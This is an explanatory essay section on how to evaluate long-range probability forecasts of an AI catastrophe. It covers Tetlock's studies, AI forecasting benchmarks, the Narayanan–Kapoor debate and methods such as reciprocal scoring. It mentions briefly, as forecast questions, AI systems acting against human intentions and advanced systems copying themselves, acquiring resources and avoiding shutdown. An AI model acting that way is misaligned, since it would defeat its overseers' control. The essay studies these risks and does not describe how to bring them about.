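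A larger record is being built. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of what experts and the public expect of AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, beyond its performance on benchmarks. The panel's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took the second survey, which asked for the probability that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize problem. But the panel started only in the summer of 2025, and its forecasts about AI's long-term effects on society can't be checked for many years.

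### Forecasts ten or more years ahead

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked for a track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that he could learn little from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that reliable weather forecasts would come into use between 1972 and 1988, but did not specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Other forecasts were precise, but the statistics for checking them are missing or contradict each other. Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, so we can't tell how confident they were in the forecasts they got wrong. Usually, we also can't compare their performance with that of a simple rule.

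Muehlhauser adds that even if the record were good, it would be hard to know how far it applied to Open Philanthropy's own forecasts, which were of a different type and made with different methods. The tournaments that made superforecasters famous don't provide a long-range record, since most of their questions closed within six months.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a small study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, avoids several of these problems. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. All these questions had closed by 2022.

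Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 on the nuclear questions, against 0.057 for everyone else. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference too small to be significant. Whether expertise helped therefore depended on the subject, even within international politics. The effect of looking further ahead also varied by subject, with each further year adding about 0.002 to the average score on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders.

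These results show that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, which some sceptics had thought impossible. But Tetlock and colleagues chose questions to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, about things that change slowly but not too rarely. Forecasters also answered in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. If Mara's 10% risk were spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100, the risk in the first five years would be about 0.7%, which people using that scale would have rounded to zero.

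The 1997 group also forecast whether nuclear weapons would be used in combat, an event more like an AI catastrophe. Their average probabilities are below.

| Within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack happened by 2022, so the specialists have the better record, with an average Brier score of 0.01 over the first two periods against 0.06 for the others. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. Their lead therefore depends on a single outcome, and it doesn't help us choose between the two groups' forecasts for 2047 and 2097, which are almost the same.

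Tetlock and colleagues suggest scoring such forecasts with a logarithmic rule, which heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. The score is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and lower is better. If a catastrophe happens, someone who gave it 1% scores 4.6 and someone who gave it 0.01% scores 9.2. Their Brier scores would hardly differ, at 0.98 and 1.00. The logarithmic rule gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a catastrophe, but it still can't score a forecast until the outcome is known.

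### AI systems as forecasters

Developers can write down how an AI system makes a forecast and run it again, whereas we can only guess at much of what went on in Mara's head. Such systems are now about as accurate as the best people on ordinary questions. By July 2026, several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test, according to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Metaculus compares a team of the best AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. The AI team lost by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026, the gap was only 0.26 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant.

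Metaculus also runs its own systems and publishes their code and instructions. In the spring it told 65 of them to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be yes or no, and then to state a probability. With the same model, instructions and news reports, anyone can apply this process to hundreds of questions. Some models' answers vary from run to run, but we can measure that too. A grader thus knows far more about this process than anyone knows about Mara's, and can collect a record for a very narrow type of process.

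The grader still has to choose the range of situations. In the spring test, the AI team did 2.51 points worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions but 3.47 points better on questions that asked for a quantity, though the samples were small. ForecastBench draws half of its questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, where looking up a lot of data can give a system an advantage. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) mentions that ForecastBench includes questions about chess players' ratings, and that Metaculus has asked about podcast rankings. A system could forecast all of these well and still forecast wars or new technologies poorly.

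The other half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and entrants receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 entrants had done better than that price, after correcting for the number of tests, and that 442 had done worse. A system could therefore do well just by copying the price, but that method is only as good as the market. The comparison with people also has a weakness, because the Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

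AI forecasters have two known weaknesses that matter especially for Mara's question. Alexander reports that, like people, they underestimate AI progress. Metaculus tells its systems that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, which is sensible for most questions but may be bad advice about a field that changes this fast. Alexander also describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions (how likely one thing is if another happens). Two of Mara's three numbers are answers to such questions. The systems have probably improved since then, but their record on ordinary questions doesn't show by how much.

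Running today's systems on questions from decades ago would quickly produce a long-range record, but their training data may contain the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites a study in which asking models to pretend that they did not know an outcome left a 52% gap in Brier scores. A system that retrieves a known answer is using a different process from the one it would need to forecast 2100, even if its code and instructions are the same.

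The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to address the lack of repeated outcomes by using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times and compare a forecast of 10% with how often the event follows from that position. They can also change one thing and see what difference it makes. Researchers can specify and sample the range of situations in the game, but they would still need to know whether a system that forecasts well there also forecasts well in the real world.

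Someone could run the same system a thousand times on Mara's question about an AI catastrophe by 2100. If its answers averaged 4% and rarely differed much from that, we would know what forecast this process gives much more exactly than we know how Mara arrived at 10%. However, all thousand forecasts would share one outcome, because the years up to 2100 happen only once, and the system's scored record would still consist of questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026.

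## The argument that an untested method deserves no weight

Mara, the superforecasters and AI systems all lack a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, and some people conclude that governments should ignore all their numbers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended this view in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They discuss human extinction, a narrower outcome than the one Mara forecast, but nearly all their argument also applies to her 10%.

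Their objection covers only public policy. They don't mind researchers making such estimates or companies using them, and they largely agree that it is fine in principle to put a probability on a one-off event. But a government has to justify its restrictions to the people affected, such as those who would lose access to openly released AI models. In their view, a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

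### What could support the number

A forecaster might appeal to past cases, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI has no useful reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class.

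A forecaster might instead deduce the number from a theory. This partly works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond.

Without past cases or a theory, the forecaster can only offer a personal judgment and ask people to trust it because of a track record. Whoever evaluates the forecaster then faces the same lack of a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who is excellent at calling elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We would not take this seriously, because we don't expect skill with elections to carry over to aliens. They think AI extinction is likewise too different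 from anything people have forecast for any track record to be evidence of skill at forecasting it.

This part of their case comes down to a short argument:

1. A government should rely on a forecaster's judgment only if someone has shown that the forecaster's method is reliable for this type of question.
2. Nobody has shown this for any method and any type of question that includes AI extinction.
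3. Therefore, no government should rely on anyone's judgment of the probability of AI extinction.

### Untested or unreliable

The first premise is stricter than Goldman's reliabilism, which doesn't require anyone to know that a method is reliable. Mara's 10% could therefore be justified by his standard even if a government could not defend it in public. This stricter standard is reasonable when a government wants to restrict what people do, but the argument then shows only that the estimates are untested. Calling them unreliable, as the essay's title does, requires evidence that they tend to be wrong.

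There is some evidence of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that estimates within the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of at least 100, so many of them must be far from the best number. The blogger titotal describes a larger discrepancy in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 2%. A follow-up survey gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was then 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. At least one of these ways of asking must produce very bad estimates.

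Titotal also gives an example of Mara's own method failing. In 2015 Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%. He divided the contest into six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and multiplied. Trump's victory doesn't refute a forecast of 2%, but Silver later acknowledged that his reasoning had been wrong. He had probably overlooked that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. If Trump's chance had been 50% at the first stage and 80% at each of the other five, his chance of winning the nomination would have been 16%.

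All this evidence concerns broad types of estimate. If ten clocks show ten different times, most of them are wrong, but one may be right. Similarly, the spread of estimates shows that "anyone's estimate of AI extinction" is an unreliable type, but some narrower type may still be reliable. The effect of the wording shows that casual answers are unstable. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with people who had studied the question for weeks to find out whether their answers are unstable too.

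Agreement would not prove reliability either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered a survey question about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than human experts give. But the models may agree because they learned from much the same writing. Narayanan and Kapoor say that averaging human forecasters' estimates does not help if most of the forecasters share a bias, and the same is true of models.

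The second premise depends on how narrowly we define the type. "Estimates of extinction from AI" has no track record, but "forecasts by superforecasters", "forecasts about AI" and "estimates that multiply several steps" have some. Narayanan and Kapoor accept broader types elsewhere in the essay. They say that skill at predicting past AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting future ones, although every milestone is new. They also say that if we trust any of the tournament's estimates of extinction, we should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because earlier research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. That argument relies on a track record on other questions, which the second premise was supposed to rule out.

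They could reply that these types are similar enough to justify a weak preference but not a policy. That is plausible, but the premise then becomes that no *sufficiently similar* type has a record, and we need a rule for what counts as sufficient. People who defend Mara by citing her 200 geopolitical forecasts need one too. The alien example doesn't supply it, because that forecast has two faults: the forecaster's record is on another subject, and the forecaster gives no evidence. If a good election forecaster announced an alien landing and produced a radio signal that astronomers had confirmed, we would take the claim seriously.

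A record on somewhat similar questions might also deserve partial weight. Suppose a grader would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% without hearing from Mara. The grader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that her skill carries over to this question, in which case 10% is the right number, and would otherwise stay at 1%. The grader's credence should then be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. Giving Mara no weight would require certainty that her skill does not carry over. The one-in-five figure and the initial 1% are also untested judgments.

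### How many forecasts would expose an exaggeration

Narayanan and Kapoor separately argue that no track record could reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. Suppose forecaster A puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and forecaster B puts it at one in a million. A might have the better track record because A is slightly better at ordinary questions, yet still exaggerate rare risks enormously.

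To show why, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G answer different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor say each forecaster must answer on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, before there is a 95% chance that F has the better average score.

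They worked only with powers of ten, so it is worth doing the calculation in full. G differs from F only on the 1% of questions with a true probability below 1%. Averaged over all questions, this costs G about 0.000025 on the logarithmic score and 0.00000033 on the Brier score. Luck has a far larger effect. The variance of a forecaster's score on one question, which measures how much the score varies by chance, is 0.25 for the logarithmic score and 0.039 for the Brier score. If *d* is F's average advantage and *V* is the variance, the number of questions each must answer is about

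*N* = 2*V*(1.645/*d*)²,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives a 95% chance. The result is about 2 billion questions for the logarithmic score, twenty times their figure, and 2 trillion for the Brier score.

However, these numbers are huge mostly because F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same questions, their forecasts are identical 99% of the time, and their luck on those questions cancels out. We can also leave out the questions on which they are bound to agree and ask only about events with a true probability below 1%.

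| Questions that F and G answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, all probabilities | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions, all probabilities | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| The same questions, all with probabilities below 1% | 1,400 | 1,000 |

A tournament could include questions about 1,400 unlikely events, of which about seven would happen. Larger exaggerations are easier to find. Suppose A gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. If A were right, about three of them would happen, and the chance that none would is only 5%. Almost certainly none will happen, which would be good evidence that A exaggerates. Distinguishing forecasts of one in ten thousand from one in a million in the same way would take about 30,000 questions, which is much less practical.

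So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that exaggeration of rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable". Their thought experiment is still a fair warning about existing track records, since forecasters have seldom answered the same long list of questions about very unlikely events. A test with 1,400 such questions would have to use events that can happen without ending the tournament, such as a dam failing or a currency collapsing within a year. Someone might judge dams well and exaggerate only the risk from AI, so the calculation removes the statistical obstacle but leaves the problem of choosing a type.

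Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens. In their view, a forecaster who is unsure should report the higher end of the range. But the score is strictly proper, so it rewards people for reporting their average. If a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the chance of extinction is 1% or 0.01%, the best number to report is about 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note that the score favours the average, but object that the middle of the range may be closer to what we mean by a person's true belief. Even if so, the average is the credence the forecaster should use when deciding what to do.

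### Comparing and scoring one-off forecasts

The essay cites with approval an earlier defence of one-off probabilities by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander asks us to imagine two oil companies that need to predict many events, such as whether a president will face impeachment. One uses the forecasts of a team like Samotsvety and the other picks random numbers from 1 to 100. The first company will do better, although each event happens only once. If someone insists that the team's numbers are not really probabilities, Alexander offers to call them "shmrobabilities", as long as we keep using them in exactly the same way.

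This answers the complaint that a probability for a one-off event is meaningless, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that such numbers have proved useful in geopolitics but deny that this record carries over to AI extinction. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a later attack on these estimates, makes the same point about calibration. It also argues that if shmrobabilities are rough guides, people should stop using them in cost-benefit calculations, and if they are serious inputs to policy, they should meet the standards for such inputs.

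The dilemma is too strict, because a rough number is sometimes enough for a calculation. Suppose a policy costs 1 unit and would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. The policy is worth its cost if the risk is above 1%, since 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1. Someone who is sure only that the risk lies between 3% and 30% can therefore support it. AI is a harder case because serious estimates of the risk fall on both sides of many such thresholds.

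Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that people who avoid numbers end up using words like "negligible", which mean different things to different readers. Alexander gives a similar example, in which people are very unlikely to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda Galaxy by 2050, but the two are not equally unlikely.

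Numbers can also be ambiguous because listeners evidently can't tell from a percentage how worried the speaker is. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would reserve the term for people whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. But Narayanan and Kapoor could discover this disagreement only because Khan had given a number, which supports Hickman.

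Hickman also argues that numbers let people say in advance how their views would change. In her example, one person puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, and the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day at 1%. Another person puts these chances at 10% and 80%. If the attack happens, the first person raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand, and the second raises theirs to 10.2%.

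Your numbers in this example can't all be right. If you give the attack a probability of 1%, and would put extinction at one in a thousand if it happened, your present credence in extinction must be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the number you gave. My numbers are consistent if I would drop to 9.2% when no attack came, since 0.8 × 10.2% + 0.2 × 9.2% = 10%. Your mistake helps Hickman's case, because we could not have found it if you had only called the risk negligible. A grader can check whether numbers are consistent before 2100 and without any track record. But passing this check is only weak evidence in a forecaster's favor, since someone with consistent numbers can still be badly wrong.

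Hickman is less convincing about changing estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that another tournament might have given different numbers, and Hickman calls this a feature, because forecasts should change with the evidence. On Metaculus, the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. Those changes followed events, but no event explains why the public's estimate of extinction risk falls by a factor of hundreds of thousands when researchers ask for odds instead of a percentage.

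Finally, Hickman suggests distrusting claims that AI is all hype when they come from people who are constantly surprised by AI progress. This is a fair test of someone who thinks AI is harmless *because* it will never be very capable, but not of someone who expects rapid progress and good defences.

### The judgment behind a policy

A government that accepts the argument and ignores every estimate of the risk of extinction from AI still has to decide whether to restrict AI. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology), asked whether uncertainty counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. Another reader made the more general point that policies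 that prepare for one future often make things worse in another, so any choice of priorities reflects a judgment about which future is more likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. They would demand the same justification from anyone who proposed restrictions because of a *low* estimate. This explains why they examine only reasons the estimates might be too high. But a burden of proof is a rule for what to do when the evidence is insufficient, and following it can also do harm. People who would die in a catastrophe have not agreed to the risk, just as users of open models have not agreed to a ban.

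*AI as Normal Technology*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay that shares the newsletter's name, gives a better answer. It argues that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and research on AI risks would be useful whether the chance of catastrophe was 10% or one in a million. For these policies, withholding a probability estimate does more or less remove the need to judge it.

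It does not do so for every policy they recommend. They also favour encouraging competition and the open release of models, though they admit this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously for now and be ready to change course. Giving this advice requires judging that the danger from a superintelligent AI is small or distant enough to be worth risking for the benefits. The advice therefore depends on a probability they have not written down, which a critic can't check as easily as Hickman's example.

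The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell goes further in *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs*, saying that people who refuse to quantify something are in effect ignoring it. A reader objected that critics of quantification would not recognise themselves in this description. Narayanan and Kapoor are a good example, since they want governments to fund research on AI risks but refuse to let an estimate of those risks justify a restriction.

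Chappell's argument in *X-Risk Agnosticism* requires only that the probability of disaster exceed a threshold. He thinks it is clearly worth spending some resources on investigating and reducing the risk unless we can be extremely confident, perhaps to within one in a million, that there will be no disaster. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to arguments of this sort in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He complains that people who defend a strong claim about the future often assign it a 1% chance without new evidence, then rely on the enormous stakes to make their case. But there are countless strong claims about the future, such as that a dictator called Carol will torture everyone for a very long time. Many of these claims exclude one another, and at most 100 mutually exclusive claims can have a probability of 1% each, so most must have far less.

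Chappell replied that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that neither side can demand that the other provide all the arguments. Thorstad's arithmetic counts against detailed stories about the distant future, which were his main target. It counts less against Mara's forecast, because "AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100" covers many different stories. We can't determine by counting the alternatives whether their total probability is 10% or 0.01%.

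Governments could also restrict AI without using a probability. According to an article in Lawfare, many scholars of regulation think that when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can quantify the costs and benefits, policymakers may choose the policy with the best worst case. So rejecting Mara's number doesn't show that governments should leave AI alone. But someone still has to decide which risks are nontrivial, because otherwise the same rule would also justify preparing for the aliens.

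In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precautionary restrictions are sometimes warranted, but say they need a stronger justification when less restrictive alternatives exist. Their dispute with people who fear a catastrophe has turned to more specific claims. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their views that advanced AI will spread slowly through society and that people can control it well enough without first making its goals match human goals. These claims are relevant to the first two of Mara's three numbers, and evidence about both will arrive long before 2100.

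## Ways to grade an estimate whose method has no record

Some evidence about Mara's first two numbers will arrive long before 2100, so a grader doesn't have to accept or reject her 10% as a whole. People have developed several ways to examine a long-range forecast before anyone knows the outcome. None avoids the generality problem entirely, but some reduce it.

### Grading the steps

A grader can look for a record that fits each of Mara's three forecasts. Her forecast of societies' dependence on AI (0.8) resembles questions about how fast people adopt a technology, and forecasters have answered many of those. Her forecast of AI systems acting against people's intentions (0.5) less closely resembles questions about what testers will soon find AI systems doing. Her forecast of the size of the death toll (0.25) does not closely resemble any question with a scored record. The grader must then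 classify three forecasts instead of one, but at least two of them are closer to familiar questions than the 10% estimate is.

The step with the worst record limits what the grader can learn. Mara multiplies her three numbers, so changing only the 0.25 to 0.05 lowers her estimate from 10% to 2%, as in the thriller example. Suppose good records show that the first number lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and the second between 0.4 and 0.6, but the third could be anything from 0.05 to 0.5. The product then lies between 1.4% and 27%. Even if the grader knew that 0.8 and 0.5 were exactly right, the product could still be anything from 2% to 20%.

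Good records for all three steps would not show that Mara chose the right steps. Suppose there is also a 6% chance, independent of her route, that people will use AI to make a weapon that kills a tenth of humanity. The total risk is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.94, or 15.4%, even though each of her three numbers is correct.

Someone could also list the steps to safety instead of the steps to disaster. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a debate in which skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong before humanity died out. A participant on the other side replied that survival requires many things to go right. If avoiding a catastrophe takes four successes, each with a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance of avoiding it is 66%, which leaves a 34% risk. Each 90% may look as reasonable as Mara's numbers. The two lists can't both be complete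 and correct, but a grader who checks them one step at a time may find nothing wrong with either.

### Grading under several types

When several types have records, a grader can rely only on what those records all imply. The invented records implied 14%, 30% or 25% for Mara's forecast, depending on the type. The grader doesn't know which figure to use, but all three suggest that her 10% is too low. They also all support the policy from the previous section that was worth adopting if the risk was above 1%. Olsson's point was that reliabilists need only a set of types that agree, and this approach applies it to numbers.

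How much the types agree depends on which ones the grader admits. Mara's forecast is also a forecast of disaster, and if it were too high in the same proportion as those of Tetlock's pessimists (70% against 12%), the corrected figure would be 1.7%. Some types would then imply that 10% is too low, and others that it is too high. The corrected figures would all still be high enough for the policy that needs a risk above 1%, but not all would be high enough for one that needs a risk above 5%.

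A critic can nearly always find another type that breaks the agreement, so the grader needs reasons for leaving some out. Leaving out "forecasts made in the same calendar month" is easy to justify, but Tetlock's pessimists, who were forecasting politics and economics decades ago, are a harder case. Since none of these records includes a forecast for 2100, they could all be misleading in the same way.

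An average of the figures depends on how they are weighted, and reliabilism doesn't supply the weights. The simple average of 14%, 30% and 25% is 23%. Including the 1.7% lowers it to about 18%, and giving that figure half of the total weight lowers it to about 12%. A grader could set the weights by finding out how well each kind of record predicts accuracy over many decades, but nobody has the data to do this. Reporting the figures separately at least shows readers how much the result depends on the kind of record used, which an average hides.

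### Questions that close sooner

Two people who disagree about what will happen by 2100 may also disagree about a question that will be settled by 2030 and whose answer would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 looking for such questions. They recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The skeptics had given AI extinction a probability below 1% in the 2022 tournament. They also recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

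The participants estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, a much narrower outcome than Mara's. It meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants debated online, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, where the two tried to summarize each other's views.

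The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI, not to the skeptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side did.

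Participants and researchers proposed about 250 ideas for short-term questions, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. From these answers, the researchers calculated how high each person should put the risk if it did not happen. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table gives the answers of a skeptic and a concerned participant, whom the researchers call Flint and Riley.

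| | Flint | Riley | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers reach this conclusion | 1% | 55% | 54 points |
| Risk of existential catastrophe, at present | 1.1% | 30% | 28.9 points |
| Risk if testers reach this conclusion | 1.3% | 35% | 33.7 points |
| Risk if they do not | 1.1% | 23.9% | 22.8 points |

If testers did not reach this conclusion, Riley would worry less and the gap would shrink. If they did, the gap would grow, because Riley would worry more and Flint would hardly change. On the study's measure, which uses logarithmic scores, learning the answer could be expected to remove about 23% of this pair's disagreement. For the median pair, the figure was only about 5%, and the gap was expected to fall from 22.7 points to 21.5. These figures cannot simply be added across questions, because the answers are probably related and the researchers did not ask how people would respond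 to several of them together.

The most informative question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates. In effect, each side treated its own kind of forecaster as the relevant type. The two sides also disagreed about Mara's kind of reasoning. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics tended to doubt that such arguments help with forecasting.

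Much of the dispute was about timing. The skeptics put the chance of a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the median skeptic gave 2450 as the year when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant gave 2045. Short-term questions can provide evidence about the pace of change, so they may become more useful as 2030 approaches. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much people should trust one side's forecasts for 2100 if that side turns out to be mostly right about 2030. To trust it more, they would have to treat its forecasts for the two dates as the same type.

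### Predicting other forecasters

Organisers can also pay people for forecasts about 2100 without waiting for the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two separate teams and rewarding each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If Mara expects the other team to research the question carefully and report honestly, her best guess about their answer is her own best guess about the truth. The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer that people can converge on without communicating.

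People could also converge on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search online, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once all three settle on one of these numbers, nobody gains by changing alone. If they know that one of them always does the careful modelling, the other two have to do it as well, but only if all three believe that careful modelling leads to the same answer.

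The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions, on topics such as Covid cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York, that closed by the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win money for accuracy, another could win money for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third knew that nobody would score their forecasts. The median errors, on a standardised scale where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. Rewarding people for matching the panel worked about as well as rewarding accuracy. Rewarding accuracy worked slightly better on a second measure, which covered people's whole range of estimates and not only their middle one.

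In another test, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated in the summer of 2020 how many Americans would die of Covid, and how many lives each of 13 policies would save. The teams did not communicate, but ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. However, their forecasts of deaths without any new policy were much too low. The median forecast was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021, but almost 379,000 people died in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021 alone. Careful forecasters can therefore share a large error. They may still have ranked the policies well, since people can be wrong about the total and right about which measures help most.

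The method also has a problem when everyone has seen the same published number. In the 2022 tournament, which used a similar reward for its most distant questions, the superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe was 2.13%. If Mara believes 10% but expects the other team to settle near 2.13%, she will earn most by reporting 2.13%. If the other team reasons the same way, the two teams will agree perfectly without having learned anything about AI. Organisers can require people to explain their reasoning and reward the best explanations, but someone with an unusual argument still does better by leaving it out if they expect others to reject it.

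The debate between the 22 forecasters suggests that careful work on this subject can lead people to different answers. When the organisers choose the other team, they are therefore also choosing a type of forecaster. Mara would do well to report a very low number if that team consisted of the study's skeptics, and a high one if it consisted of the concerned participants.

Readers can also mistake a prediction about opinions for a prediction about events. In the expert panel described earlier, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel's members would *say* in 2030 that a scenario of rapid AI progress was the closest match. The panel's report originally presented this as a 23% probability that progress would be rapid. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, welcomes a correction of this error.

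### Checks that need no outcome

A grader can already check a forecast for some faults, such as incoherence, which means holding credences that can't all be right. Hickman's cyberattack example is one case. Rosenberg and colleagues give another that is easy to miss. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later raising that estimate above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the full 0.1%.

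Reliabilists can accept this check because correcting incoherent credences can improve accuracy whatever happens. Suppose someone gives 10% to a catastrophe and 80% to there being none. The two should add up to 100%, so we raise each by 5 points, to 15% and 85%. The sum of the squared gaps between credence and truth value then falls from 1.45 to 1.445 if there is a catastrophe, and from 0.05 to 0.045 if there is not. The improvement is guaranteed but tiny, and someone who gave 90% to a catastrophe and 10% to there being none would also have passed the check.

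Another fault is giving different answers to the same question. The 22 forecasters answered the question about METR twice, with slightly different wording. The concerned group's median was 40% after about ten minutes on the question and 25% after about an hour, so the change may have come from the extra time rather than the wording. The skeptics' median was 1% both times. Such changes matter to a reliabilist because if the same person gives 40% and 25% on the same evidence, at least one of the answers must be 7.5 points or more from the best credence. But stability doesn't prove accuracy, since a person who answered 1% to every question would be perfectly stable.

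A grader can also ask whether the forecaster used the available evidence. This is the evidentialist's test, but reliabilists can use it too if using more evidence tends to make forecasts more accurate. In Dunn's example of the swollen fingers, asking about pain improves the doctor's average Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. We can calculate this benefit only because we know how often patients with severe pain have a break. Nobody knows how often theoretical arguments about AI are right, so a grader can check whether Mara considered them but not whether she weighted them correctly.

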